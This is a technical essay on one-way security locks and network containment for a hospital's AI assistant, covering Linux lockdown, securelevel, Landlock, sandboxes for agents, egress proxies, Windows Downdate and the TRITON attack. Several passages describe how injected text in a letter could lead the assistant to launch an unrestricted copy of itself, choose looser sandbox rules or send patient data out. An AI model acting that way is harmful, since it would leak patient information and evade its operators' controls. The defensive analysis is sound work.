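| None | No extra limits |
| Integrity | Change the running kernel, for example by loading unsigned code into it or writing to its memory |
| Confidentiality | Any of that, or read kernel memory, including with tracing tools |

The Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists the blocked features, which go beyond writing to memory. For instance, root cannot replace the running kernel with an unsigned one, or hibernate the machine if that would save the kernel unencrypted on disk.

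The confidentiality level protects secrets that even root should not see, such as a signing key. According to Garrett, Linux has no good way to mark which parts of kernel memory contain secrets, so this level blocks reading all of it. That also prevents a lot of legitimate debugging, and he recommends that general-purpose versions of Linux use only the integrity level. One of his readers wanted to use lockdown but couldn't, because even the integrity level stopped his computer from hibernating, although its disk was encrypted. A ward server that runs day and night wouldn't need to hibernate.

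The rule for changing the level is a single comparison in the source code, which David Howells of Red Hat wrote. Number the levels 0, 1 and 2 from loose to strict, and let *L* be the current level and *r* the requested one. The kernel refuses the request if *L* ≥ *r*, and otherwise sets *L* to *r*. Suppose a server starts at "none" and root makes three requests:

| Request | Current level | Is *L* ≥ *r*? | Result |
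|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | None | 0 ≥ 1, no | The level becomes integrity |
| None | Integrity | 1 ≥ 0, yes | The kernel refuses |
| Confidentiality | Integrity | 1 ≥ 2, no | The level becomes confidentiality |

One of Garrett's readers made the second kind of request on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and asked whether he would have to reinstall the system. Half an hour later he reported that restarting had reset the level to "none".

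Every accepted request raises *L*, so the current level is always the strictest requested since the machine started. This is the strictest-value-wins rule again, with a maximum instead of a minimum because Linux gives stricter levels higher numbers.

The kernel makes a similar comparison when a program tries to use a restricted feature. Each feature has a position on one ordered list, and the kernel blocks the feature if the current level is at or above that position. It also logs the program's name and the feature for administrators to review.

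Nikolay Borisov (2025) proposed letting administrators turn on each restriction separately. A reviewer objected that this would give a false sense of security, because blocking one route often leaves another open. For example, a machine might reject unsigned kernel code but still let root write to the memory that contains the signature check.

### Why lockdown should start at boot

Howells's code accepts a level from the kernel's build configuration, an option passed to the kernel at startup, or a file that root can write to later. The restrictions are the same in each case, but an attacker with root access can undo some of these settings more easily than others.

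Suppose the ward server raises its level with a startup script. The attacker can't lower the level, but he can delete the line that raises it and restart the server, which then runs unlocked. A boot option locks the kernel before any ordinary program runs, but root can usually edit the boot options too.

A level built into the kernel is harder to remove. The attacker could try to install a different kernel, but *Secure Boot*, a firmware feature that starts only software with a valid signature, would reject an unsigned one. Secure Boot doesn't usually check the boot options, though. According to Linux man-pages, the `lsm=` option lists the security modules that the kernel starts, and lockdown works only if it is on the list. The hospital would therefore have to protect the boot options even when the level is built in.

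A typing error can also leave the machine unlocked, unless the kernel has a level built in. If an administrator writes `lockdown=integrty`, for example, Howells's code returns an error without setting a level.

Secure Boot does not necessarily turn lockdown on. Howells's file contains no such trigger, although the manual page states that lockdown turns on automatically under Secure Boot on most modern PCs. A patch listed in *February 2026 Archives by date* (2026), from the kernel's security mailing list, is titled "remove Secure Boot untruth". Some versions of Linux do appear to add the trigger themselves, and one of Garrett's readers reported it for Ubuntu 20.04. Hamza Mahfooz (2025), in *security*, proposed a function that would let other parts of the kernel turn lockdown on. An administrator can check whether lockdown is on by reading the current level from the file `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown`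 after each restart.

### Securelevel on BSD systems

The BSD operating systems, a separate family from Linux, have an older switch called `securelevel`. OpenBSD's *securelevel* describes four levels, from −1 to 2. Root can raise the level at any time, but only `init`, the first program to run, can lower it. FreeBSD is stricter. Its *Clarify the handling of the securelevel* states that even `init` cannot lower the level, so lowering it requires a restart.

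Level 1 restricts direct access to memory and disks, as lockdown does. It also prevents root from removing the *immutable* flag from a file, and nobody can change a file while it has this flag. The hospital could lock the assistant's mode against its own administrators by writing `mode: local` in the settings file, marking the file immutable and then raising the level to 1. Linux lockdown doesn't offer this, because it protects the kernel and leaves root free to edit ordinary files.

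The weak point is again the startup process. NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel(9)* warns that the administrator must protect every program that runs before the level goes up, and every file that those programs read. Otherwise, an attacker with root access could add a command to a startup script and restart the machine. The command would run at level 0, where it could remove the flag and change the mode to CONNECTED. The hospital would have to make the startup scripts and everything they use immutable too, and it could easily miss a file.

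At level 2, root cannot change the firewall's rules. This would suit LOCAL, but it would also stop the security team from blocking another address in an emergency. NetBSD handles disks better at this level, because an administrator can change a disk from read-write to read-only but not back.

### Limits that a process places on itself

Lockdown and securelevel apply to the whole machine. Linux also lets a *process* (a single running program) give up permissions for itself and every program it starts.

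- **`no_new_privs`** is a flag that prevents a process from gaining permissions by starting another program. Normally, a program such as `sudo` runs as root no matter who starts it. With the flag set, it gets only the permissions of the process that started it.
- **seccomp** filters *system calls*, which are the requests that a process makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a program.
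- **Landlock** limits the folders that a process can read or write and the network ports it can use.

A process cannot clear its `no_new_privs` flag or remove a seccomp filter or a set of Landlock rules. It can add more filters and rule sets, and the kernel then allows an action only if every one of them allows it. Unless a process has special privileges, it must set `no_new_privs` before it uses seccomp filters or Landlock. Without this requirement, a process could start `sudo` under a filter that makes some of `sudo`'s system calls fail, and perhaps trick `sudo` into misusing root's permissions.

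Child processes inherit all these limits. With Landlock, a Python script that bypasses Claude Code's own file rules is still under the same restrictions as the agent that started it. If injected text leads the ward assistant to start a second copy of itself in CONNECTED mode, that copy is restricted too.

These limits don't cover a copy of the assistant launched separately, as happened in the Nx malware attack, unless the program that launches it applies them first. The assistant might also get around them by using a program outside the sandbox, such as a background service that runs commands on request.

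### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that uses seccomp and Landlock to confine the code that AI agents run. It needs neither containers (packages with their own files and network) nor root (administrator) access. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, including scripts that no human has read. Putting each one in a container adds a noticeable delay and often requires root access.

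It divides its rules by when they can be decided. *Static rules*, such as which folders a command may read and which system calls it may never make, don't depend on what the command does later, and the kernel enforces them directly. *Runtime decisions* depend on details that appear only when the command makes a call, such as the arguments it passes to another program. For these, seccomp pauses the call and hands it to a separate *supervisor* process.

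When an agent runs a command:

1. Sandlock creates a child process.
2. The child applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter.
3. The child waits until the supervisor is ready to receive calls.
4. The child starts the command, which is now confined from its first instruction.

Runtime decisions are harder to get right. The supervisor might read a program's arguments and approve them, but another part of the confined code could then change them before the kernel reads them again. Sandlock therefore freezes every process that could change that memory, and refuses the call if it can't. It also won't run on Linux versions older than 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs. Sandlock fails closed in both cases, which makes it less convenient to use.

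The extra complexity is worth accepting because installing a software package requires the network, but running the package's tests may not. An agent developer can have the supervisor watch for the first test and then withdraw network access for the rest of the run, without restarting anything. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on command names to block attacks, because an attacker can rename a program. They use the name only as a signal to tighten the rules.

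Sandlock prevents a command from loosening its own restrictions, but it does not constrain the agent software that launches the command. Its design assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent software are trustworthy. If the model can choose the rules for each command, injected text could lead it to choose looser rules for the next one, so the hospital would need to keep the model from making that choice. Alternatively, Sandlock lets the assistant's program apply the static rules to itself after it starts. The program would then have to do without runtime decisions, because the supervisor must be a separate process.

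Another option is to divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read patient files without a network connection and pass its output to a second stage that has a connection but can't open the files. The split doesn't restrict what the first stage passes on, so its output could still give the second stage a patient's name.

On Wang and Zheng's workstation, the `echo` command took about 5 milliseconds longer in Sandlock than without it (median of 20 runs). Docker, a widely used container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Fifty such commands would take an extra quarter of a second in Sandlock, or about 13 seconds in total in Docker. A database handled about as many requests per second inside Sandlock as outside.

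The evidence for its security is thinner. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten gave the right result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they don't test whether a skilled attacker could escape. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, whose name is on the public code, so an independent test would be useful.

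### Locks stored in firmware

Linux loses its lockdown level when the machine shuts down. Windows can keep some of its security settings in *firmware*, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Most modern PCs use a type called UEFI.

*Virtualization-based security* (VBS) creates an isolated environment that is meant to stay safe even if an attacker takes over the Windows kernel. The memory integrity feature uses this environment to check code before the kernel runs it, and Credential Guard uses it to protect login secrets. An administrator can set each feature to "Enabled without lock" or "Enabled with UEFI lock".

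The feature does the same job either way. The lock changes who can turn it off:

| | Without lock | With UEFI lock |
|---|---|---|
| Where Windows keeps the setting | In its own settings database, the registry | Also in firmware variables |
| Turning it off remotely | An administrator changes a policy or registry value | Not possible |
| Turning off Credential Guard | A policy change and a restart | Commands, a restart and a key press at the machine |
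| Turning off memory integrity | A policy change and a restart | Someone turns off Secure Boot in the firmware menu |

An attacker who steals an administrator's password can turn off the unlocked version from anywhere, but turning off the locked version also requires someone at the machine.

Official advice differs on whether to use the lock. Microsoft's *Enable virtualization-based protection of code integrity* recommends the version without it unless an organisation wants to prevent remote changes. A security guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026) favours the lock as more secure, but notes that administrators cannot then turn the feature off remotely. Microsoft has a practical reason for caution, since memory integrity can conflict with a device driver and, in rare cases, stop a computer from starting. A company with ten thousand laptops would not want to send a technician to each one,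 but the hospital has only one ward server, which a technician can walk to.

The lock is much weaker on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a physical one. According to Microsoft, an administrator of the physical machine can turn off VBS for a virtual machine with one command. If another company hosts the ward assistant on a virtual machine, the lock protects the feature from the hospital's staff and anyone who breaks into the virtual machine, but not from the hosting company.

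### Physical access and kernel flaws

Some Linux kernels allowed a person at the machine to lift lockdown without restarting. The manual page *kernel_lockdown* (Howells, 2020) describes a key combination, SysRq+x, that worked only on a directly attached keyboard and only if the kernel's configuration permitted it. The 2025 version no longer mentions the key combination. OpenBSD has a similar weakness because its built-in kernel debugger can change the securelevel. If an administrator disables the debugger before raising the level, root can't turn it back on afterward.

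A required key press can be a useful protection because malware can't physically press a key. But it protects the ward only if the server is in a locked room. Many servers also have a management card that lets administrators type over the network as though they were at the machine. The hospital should check whether input from this card counts as a key press.

A flaw in the kernel can let an attacker defeat a one-way switch without physical access to the machine. The lockdown level is a number in kernel memory, and that memory has to stay writable so that root can raise the level. An attacker who finds a way to write there could set the number back to zero, bypassing the comparison that normally prevents this. *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026) lists a patch for a flaw in Landlock that let network connections bypass it. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks that Sandlock is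 meant to stop, and recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers.

The usual remedy is to install updates promptly. But that only helps if an attacker can't put the old version back.

### Windows Downdate

A *rollback attack* replaces up-to-date software with an older version that has known flaws. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this by itself, because the vendor also signed the old version, and that signature remains valid until someone revokes it.

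In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, presented a rollback attack on Windows called Windows Downdate. SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations* reports that he could install old versions of core Windows components, including the kernel, while the computer still showed that it was up to date. This made flaws that Microsoft had fixed years earlier usable again.

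Leviev blamed part of this on a design flaw that let less privileged parts of Windows update components in more privileged parts (Help Net Security, *"Perfect" Windows downgrade attack turns fixed vulnerabilities into zero-days*, 2024). The flaw had been there for almost a decade. Letting an assistant write to the file that sets its own mode would be a similar mistake.

He also got around the UEFI lock. If one of the VBS files failed its check at startup, Windows started without VBS, even though the lock still kept the setting at "enabled". Windows failed open when it couldn't apply the setting, and the cloud fallback in the hospital's assistant had the same fault.

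Windows had a "Mandatory" flag that could prevent this by making startup fail if the VBS files are damaged. But turning on the UEFI lock did not set the flag, and Microsoft did not document it until September 2024. Leviev thought most Windows systems were probably vulnerable.

The attack was significantly limited because the attacker already needed administrator rights. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Kernel Mode Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024) rates the main flaw's severity at 6.7 out of 10. A related flaw scored higher, at 7.3, because an attacker with an ordinary account could exploit it by persuading an administrator to restore the system to an earlier state. Microsoft fixed that flaw on 8 October 2024, according to its *Windows Update Stack Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2024).

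Microsoft did not finish repairing the main flaw until July 2025, partly because it had to block many old files without breaking working computers. It now uses two block lists, described in its *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024).

The default list loads each time Windows starts and prevents old VBS files from running during that session. Users don't have to do anything, and they can still uninstall an update that causes problems.

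Administrators can add a stricter list that is also locked in the firmware. If anyone removes this list or replaces it with an older one, the computer won't start. It shows no error message and may restart repeatedly. Reformatting the disk doesn't help, because the lock is in the firmware. To get the computer to start again, someone has to turn off Secure Boot at the machine. Recovery disks may not work unless they were updated beforehand. An organisation that adds the stricter list without testing it could lock itself out of its computers.

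Some newer versions of Windows also tie the encryption keys for VBS data to the block list. If an attacker rolls back both the Windows files and the list, the computer can start but can't decrypt the protected data. Microsoft allows users to go back one update without losing access, unless they have added the stricter list. When Windows starts, it records the list's version so that another machine can check it.

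Microsoft considers the repair complete for every version of Windows it supported in July 2025. Free updates for Windows 10 ended that October, so a hospital that still uses it may not receive block lists for flaws found since then.

Rolling back AI software can also restore old flaws. If a technician reinstalls a version of Claude Code from before 2.1.53 to solve another problem, the flaw in its trust check returns. The hospital can set a minimum version for the ward assistant that can only increase, which makes the version number a one-way switch too. But a new version might summarise letters badly, and the hospital would want the old one back. It could copy Microsoft's allowance and permit a return to the previous version, unless that version has a known security flaw.

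## Network limits enforced outside the system

A firewall on another machine keeps working even if someone rolls the assistant back to a flawed version, because the firewall doesn't depend on the assistant's code. Limits like this are especially useful for network access, since the hospital can't get patient text back once it has left the hospital's network.

### An offline setting and a missing route

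Many programs have a setting such as `offline: true`. In an AI assistant, this setting doesn't restrict scripts that the assistant writes and runs, just as Claude Code's rules for its own tools don't. The assistant itself may also connect if its developers add a feature and forget to make it check the setting. If the machine has no route to outside networks, any attempt to connect to one fails, whichever program makes it.

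Proxy settings have the same weakness. A *proxy* is a program that opens connections on behalf of other programs, and it can refuse destinations that aren't on its *allowlist*. Programs usually find the proxy's address in environment variables, which an agent can see and delete. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, states that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." In the system it describes, the network itself blocks direct outbound traffic from each sandbox. Every sandbox also tries at startup to reach three addresses that should be blocked, and the run fails if any of them responds.

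Without such a check, a wrong label can go unnoticed. *Sandman* (2026) describes another training system, where all six sandboxes labelled "egress-denied" (no outbound traffic) reached the internet in a live test. Only a patched version of the software that creates sandboxes actually installed the block. Installing rules for both outbound and inbound traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

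The inbound rules are necessary too. In an earlier test of the same system, an unrelated sandbox ran commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. If the ward server can't open connections but accepts them from any computer in the building, someone in the office can still connect to it and collect the letters.

### One request through three barriers

Suppose an attacker has used a referral letter to take full control of the assistant's program, and the assistant tries to send the letter to an outside address.

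In the simplest arrangement, the assistant runs in a container with no network interface. If it asks the kernel to open a connection, it gets an error because the kernel has nothing to send the data through. The assistant still has to reach the local model and the nurse's screen, so the hospital gives it a *socket*, which here is a channel to one other program on the same server. If that program forwards messages to outside networks, the assistant can reach them without an interface of its own.

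For wards that need one or two outside services, such as a national drug database, the hospital can put a filtering proxy at the other end of the socket. When the assistant requests the drug database, the proxy opens the connection itself and passes the data along. It rejects a request to connect to the attacker's address because that address isn't on its list.

The hospital could also move the proxy to a separate machine and connect the ward server to nothing else. The request takes the same path but leaves the ward server before anything checks it. Taking over the ward server's kernel no longer gives the attacker access to the list.

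| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls the assistant can still change | What the attacker would need to remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No network interface | Summaries, files the assistant may write, and messages to the program at the other end of the socket | Control of the server's kernel or of that program |
| Proxy on the same server | All of that, and the content of requests to the drug database | Control of the server's kernel or of the proxy |
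| Proxy on a separate machine | The same as with a proxy on the same server | Control of the separate machine |

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that data could leak through any allowed destination. A search sent to the drug database, for example, can contain a patient's name as easily as a drug's, and moving the proxy doesn't prevent that.

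### What OpenShell locks and what it leaves open

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents such as Claude Code in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a *supervisor* outside the sandbox decides on every connection:

1. The agent tries to open a connection or look up an address.
2. A component inside the sandbox identifies the program that made the request and passes the request to the supervisor.
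3. The supervisor compares the destination and the program with the policy.
4. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it, adds any password or key the service needs, and relays the data.

The agent holds only placeholders for those passwords and keys. If the sandbox loses contact with the supervisor, it freezes the agent, and OpenShell shuts the agent down if the connection doesn't recover in time.

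OpenShell can block other routes by turning off networking in the agent's container or by giving its virtual machine no network device. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, it relies on network rules that a separate add-on must enforce. NVIDIA tells operators to check that the add-on enforces them, which is sensible given what happened to the six sandboxes in *Sandman*.

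This design is recent. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* still described a supervisor inside each sandbox, where it would have been much closer to an attacker who took over the sandbox.

An OpenShell policy has four parts, and an operator can change two of them while the agent runs.

| Part of the policy | How OpenShell enforces it | Can it change in a running sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | No |
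| Processes | A restricted user account and seccomp | No |
| Network | The supervisor's proxy | Yes |
| Access to model providers and other services | Passwords and keys that the supervisor adds to approved requests | Yes |

To change the file or process rules, an operator has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. The file *security policy* in OpenShell's code repository explains that this is because a process cannot remove its Landlock rules or undo a change of user account. The network rules are in a separate program that checks each request, and OpenShell can replace them all in one step. This suits programmers, who often discover halfway through a task that the agent needs another source of packages and don't want to lose its work.

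OpenShell's division between fixed and changeable settings doesn't suit the hospital. LOCAL's read-only access to documents would be fixed from the start, but an operator could give a running sandbox internet access and the key to a cloud model. OpenShell's network policy therefore prevents the agent, but not operators, from opening network access.

An operator can also widen the policy with very little thought. When the agent requests an address outside the policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator. NVIDIA says that approving the request "permanently widens the running sandbox's policy". The approved address survives a restart, unlike a Linux lockdown level that someone raised by hand. To revoke access, the hospital would have to remove the address from the policy or destroy the sandbox.

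The agent can propose network rules. A program called the *policy prover* uses formal verification to work out what a proposal would newly allow. It flags changes such as sending credentials to a new host or using a new type of web request, and these wait for a person to review them. Proposals with no flagged changes can apparently go through automatically. This is another case of weak tranquility, although a formal check of a short list of rules is much easier to trust than a model's judgement. The ward could do without proposals, because its list of addresses should hardly ever change.

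### Tightening a policy while the agent runs

Hot reload helps in an overnight emergency. If the security team learns that someone has compromised the drug database, the team can remove the database's address from the policy without stopping the assistant. However, as of May 2026, NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a gap in what the new policy covers.

For ordinary web traffic that OpenShell inspects, the proxy closes existing connections before it forwards another request, and the next request has to pass the new rules. A *raw stream* is a connection that OpenShell relays without checking each message, such as a database connection, an encrypted connection that an operator has exempted from inspection, or a web connection that stays open for messages in both directions. Tightening the policy does not interrupt a raw stream that is already open. If the assistant opened one to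 the drug database at 2:50, it can keep sending data through it after the team removes the address at 3:00. The team would have to stop the sandbox to be sure that the connection is closed.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a stricter method, used in another system for training agents. Each sandbox starts with broader network access for setup, then switches to the agent's network policy before the agent runs its first command. The switch command finishes only after the new policy is in force and every connection opened under the old one has closed. In the hospital, this method would also interrupt legitimate downloads, but they could be restarted, and the hospital would know when the old permissions had ended.

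OpenShell's policies can also be less strict than they appear. An operator can limit an address to certain types of request, for example letting the assistant read from the drug database but not write to it. By default, the proxy logs requests that break such a rule but still forwards them. It blocks them only if the operator sets `enforcement` to `enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting with logging to find mistakes in the rules, which is reasonable for development, but the hospital would have to remember to turn on enforcement afterwards. Connections to addresses that aren't in the policy fail under either setting.

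The file rules had a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* in May 2026, the default option, `best_effort`, let a sandbox start with only a warning if the machine didn't support Landlock. OpenShell now won't start without a basic set of Landlock rules, but it may still skip some of the operator's own file rules unless the operator chooses `hard_requirement`.

### What an allowlist can and can't check

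The simplest allowlist contains IP addresses. Outside services change these often, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, uses host names instead. It typically blocks all outside access from sandboxes that run an agent's code. A task that needs access must have a person's approval and go through a proxy that inspects its traffic.

Allowing access to a whole host name can still permit too much. Agents in the *Avalon-M1* system used public package registries for ordinary work, but those registries also contained some of the solutions to their tasks. To stop the agents from downloading these solutions, the system's proxy checks the path and type of each request. The hospital has a similar problem if the drug database shares a host name with a forum where anyone can post.

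Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that checks URL paths has to decrypt it. The proxy presents its own certificate to the program inside the sandbox, reads the request, and encrypts it again before sending it on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, notes that this fails with software that accepts only one particular certificate. The operator then has to block that software or let its traffic through unread.

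Reflection trained its Beam model in sandboxes, each with its own network component. The component receives the sandbox's traffic, drops whatever the policy doesn't allow, and opens new connections for the rest. It works independently of the technology that isolates the sandbox, so the network policy doesn't depend on the type of sandbox. This helped when Reflection moved some tasks from one type to another because of compatibility problems.

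The allowed connections then pass through a shared service that logs which sandbox made each request. Reflection also redirects many package downloads to copies on its own servers. The hospital could do the same with the drug database, so the assistant would need no outside address. It would keep a copy in the building and update it every night from a machine that holds no patient records.

### Airlock

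OpenShell's supervisor and sandbox may still depend on the same host operating system. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the supervisor its own virtual machine, separate from the agent's. Both are *confidential virtual machines*, meaning that the processor and its firmware protect each one's memory from the other machine and from the host.

The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. When the agent opens a connection, the request travels to the supervisor's machine through memory that only the two machines share. The supervisor checks the request against the policy and opens the real connection with its own network card. The supervisor's machine also checks each file request before serving it. Landlock depends on the agent's kernel, but these checks still apply if an attacker takes over that kernel.

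Airlock has two kinds of network rule, and only one is fixed. The first sets which virtual machines may share memory and signal each other. Each machine supplies its own copy, the firmware checks that the copies agree, and nobody can change the installed rule while the machines run. The second is OpenShell's usual list of permitted outside addresses, which the supervisor holds. The agent can't edit that list, but Airlock doesn't guarantee that the list stays unchanged. An operator who could add the cloud model's address in OpenShell could presumably also add it in Airlock. To lock LOCAL against operators as well, the hospital would have to fix the list before startup.

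Abdollahi and colleagues ran twelve agent tasks six times each, with OpenShell in a single virtual machine and then with Airlock.

| Average per task | OpenShell in one machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local work, excluding the model and remote tools | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |

Total time rose much less than the time spent on local work because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Results varied considerably between runs. For tasks that mainly used the disk, the total was 4% lower with Airlock, probably because the agents happened to take fewer steps. In a separate test, the channel between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a socket between two programs in one machine. That would matter for large downloads but would make little difference for a referral letter.

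Airlock can also keep a log that an attacker can't rewrite, by sending its records to a ledger service run by Microsoft, which employs several of the researchers. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, which took 259 milliseconds on average and added 3.8 seconds to a task. The ledger conflicts with LOCAL because it needs an outbound connection and records files that the agent creates, renames or deletes, so a patient's name in a filename could end up in the cloud. A ward would need a similar ledger inside the hospital.

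No commercial processor had the required Arm security features when the researchers built the prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a small development board that imitated the missing features in software. They expect hardware with these features to be faster, but nobody has tested this yet. The time measurements don't cover whether the agents' answers were correct.

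Airlock does not protect against physical attacks, someone shutting the service down, or the misuse of services that the policy permits. It limits hidden signalling between the agent's machine and the host but can't rule it out. For the hospital, the misuse of permitted services matters most, because Airlock does not remove the patient's name from the drug search.

### An offline assistant at two power plants

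GE Vernova, a maker of power plant equipment, has deployed an AI assistant at two gas power plants whose policies don't allow plant data to leave the site. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes how engineers use the assistant after an emergency shutdown to find which conditions in the control software could have caused the shutdown. Tracing these conditions by hand can take hours.

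The local model, the application and its database run on one server at the plant. The assistant reads alarms and past measurements from the plant's systems, but it can't write to the control system or operate anything. This setup is very close to LOCAL, and the assistant was limited to a model that would fit on the server.

Fu and Gabriel first let the model plan its own searches of the control software. They later replaced this with eight fixed search operations, leaving the model only to interpret questions that simple rules can't and to explain the results. They compared the two designs on 40 questions, three times each, with the same local model.

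| | Model plans the searches | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Average text processed per question | 24,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

Giving a small model less to do made it faster and apparently more accurate, though another language model scored the answers and all the questions came from templates about one part of the control software. The hospital could try this before concluding that it needs the cloud model. For example, ordinary software could find the right guideline and the small model could summarise it. The experiment didn't include a large cloud model, so it can't show how much of the gap between the two this would close.

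The field example is also limited to a replay of one shutdown from October 2025. The plants' policies keep usage data from leaving too, so Fu and Gabriel can't report whether engineers now find causes faster. A hospital with an offline assistant would have the same problem unless it collected its own measurements on site.

### What restrictions cost coding agents

Coding agents have more to lose from a locked network, because they constantly download packages. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the cost for twelve agents on 89 programming tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under three policies:

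- **Control:** full administrator rights and open internet access.
- **Non-root:** an ordinary user account, with the network and files still open.
- **Strict:** an ordinary account with further limits on privileges, mostly read-only files, and a proxy that allows 205 domains.

The agents could not reconfigure the proxy, and tests before each run confirmed that every restriction worked. Under the strict policy, all twelve agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%.

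Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strict policy forbids, which made them impossible. Excluding them gives a fairer measure of how the agents performed under the policy.

| Outcome on the other 82 tasks | Control | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

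Removing the agents' administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, before any network limit was in place. The network, file and privilege limits together accounted for the other 1.8. The network limit therefore probably prevented few tasks from being completed, although the experiment never tested it alone. It made only one task impossible by itself, since agents could usually get an equivalent package from an allowed site.

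In two tasks that the researchers ran 100 times each under the control and strict policies, the median cost roughly tripled under the strict policy, almost always because the agent sought those alternatives by building a missing tool from its source code or looking for substitute data. Attempts to reach blocked addresses were also the most common reason for refusals, and runs with at least one such refusal had about ten on average.

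Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, and a blocked address returned only an error code. A clear explanation might save some of these attempts. The study, by the company Accomplish AI, measures the policies' drawbacks but not how well they stop attacks.

Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's standard solution under the strict policy before testing any agent, and the results predicted most of the drop in the agents' success. Where the standard solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). Where it failed but another solution was possible, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The hospital can run a similar check by listing what the ward assistant does in a normal week and trying each job by hand with the network disconnected. Summarising a letter will work, and a job that fails can be moved to the office or given a local copy of the data it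 needs.

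## Key switches, fuses and missing network hardware

Someone with the right password can change most network limits without leaving their desk. A physical lock makes them walk to the machine and turn a key, plug in a cable or open the case. That helps only if software can't do the same job for them, and physical locks differ on this point:

- A *software-read switch* has a position that a program checks before it acts.
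- A *circuit-breaking switch* opens the circuit, so no signal gets through whatever the software does.
- With *absent hardware*, the machine has no working part that could make the connection. Either nobody installed one, or the manufacturer disabled it permanently with a fuse.

The hospital could keep the ward assistant in LOCAL in any of three ways. The assistant's program could read a key switch on the front of the server, the switch could sit in the network cable, or the server could have no outside connection. Industrial plants have long used key switches that are read by software, and one attack showed the limits of this arrangement.

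### Run and program positions

A *programmable logic controller* is a small computer that operates machinery. It repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program, and sets valves and motors. The program may stay the same for months, so many controllers have a key switch that separates running from programming. With the key at RUN, the controller follows its program and blocks attempts to load a new one. Turning the key to PROGRAM lets an engineer load a new program from a computer.

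Many controllers also have a REMOTE position, which lets an engineer change the mode from a computer over the network. This saves the engineer from walking to the controller, but while the key is in REMOTE, it does not physically lock the mode.

A *safety controller* is a separate device that shuts a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Schneider Electric sells a range of these controllers called Triconex. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains that they accept a new program only when their key switch is set to PROGRAM, and that someone has to turn the switch with a physical key.

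### The TRITON attack

The FBI says attackers used malware called TRITON, or HatMan, against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. If the safety controllers were disabled, a dangerous fault elsewhere in the plant might not trigger a shutdown.

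*HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes malware that has two parts. One part runs on a PC and communicates with the controller. The PC loads the other part, a piece of code, into the controller, where it adds functions to the firmware in memory. The attackers could then send network messages that made the controller read or change its memory, or run more code.

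SecurityWeek reported that Schneider told customers the malware could deliver its payload only to a controller whose key was set to PROGRAM. Someone had presumably left the key in that position while the plant was running. By failing closed, the controllers protected the plant better than the key did. FireEye, a security company that investigated, found that the controllers shut the process down after a check between their duplicate processors failed.

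Turning the key back would not have removed the attackers. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an updated official analysis, which found that the added code worked in every key position, including RUN. The reason becomes clear from how a software-read switch works:

1. The key's position puts a signal on one of the controller's inputs.
2. The firmware reads the signal.
3. When a request for a new program arrives, the firmware refuses it unless the signal means PROGRAM.

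The key does not disconnect the network, so requests reach the firmware in every key position, and only the comparison in the third step stops them. Code already in the firmware can skip that comparison and accept the attackers' messages. Linux lockdown has the same weakness once an attacker can write to kernel memory.

Turning the key to RUN would still have helped. The intact firmware would have blocked the first download, so the attackers would have needed another way in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in PROGRAM, and to remove the key and store it securely. I think the alarm is more useful, because people forget keys. But it has to alert operators before an attacker gets in, since altered firmware could report the wrong switch position.

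Cisco notes that loading a complete new program deletes the malicious code. To load one, an engineer has to turn the key to PROGRAM, the same position the attackers needed, so the plant should disconnect the controller from the network before anyone turns the key.

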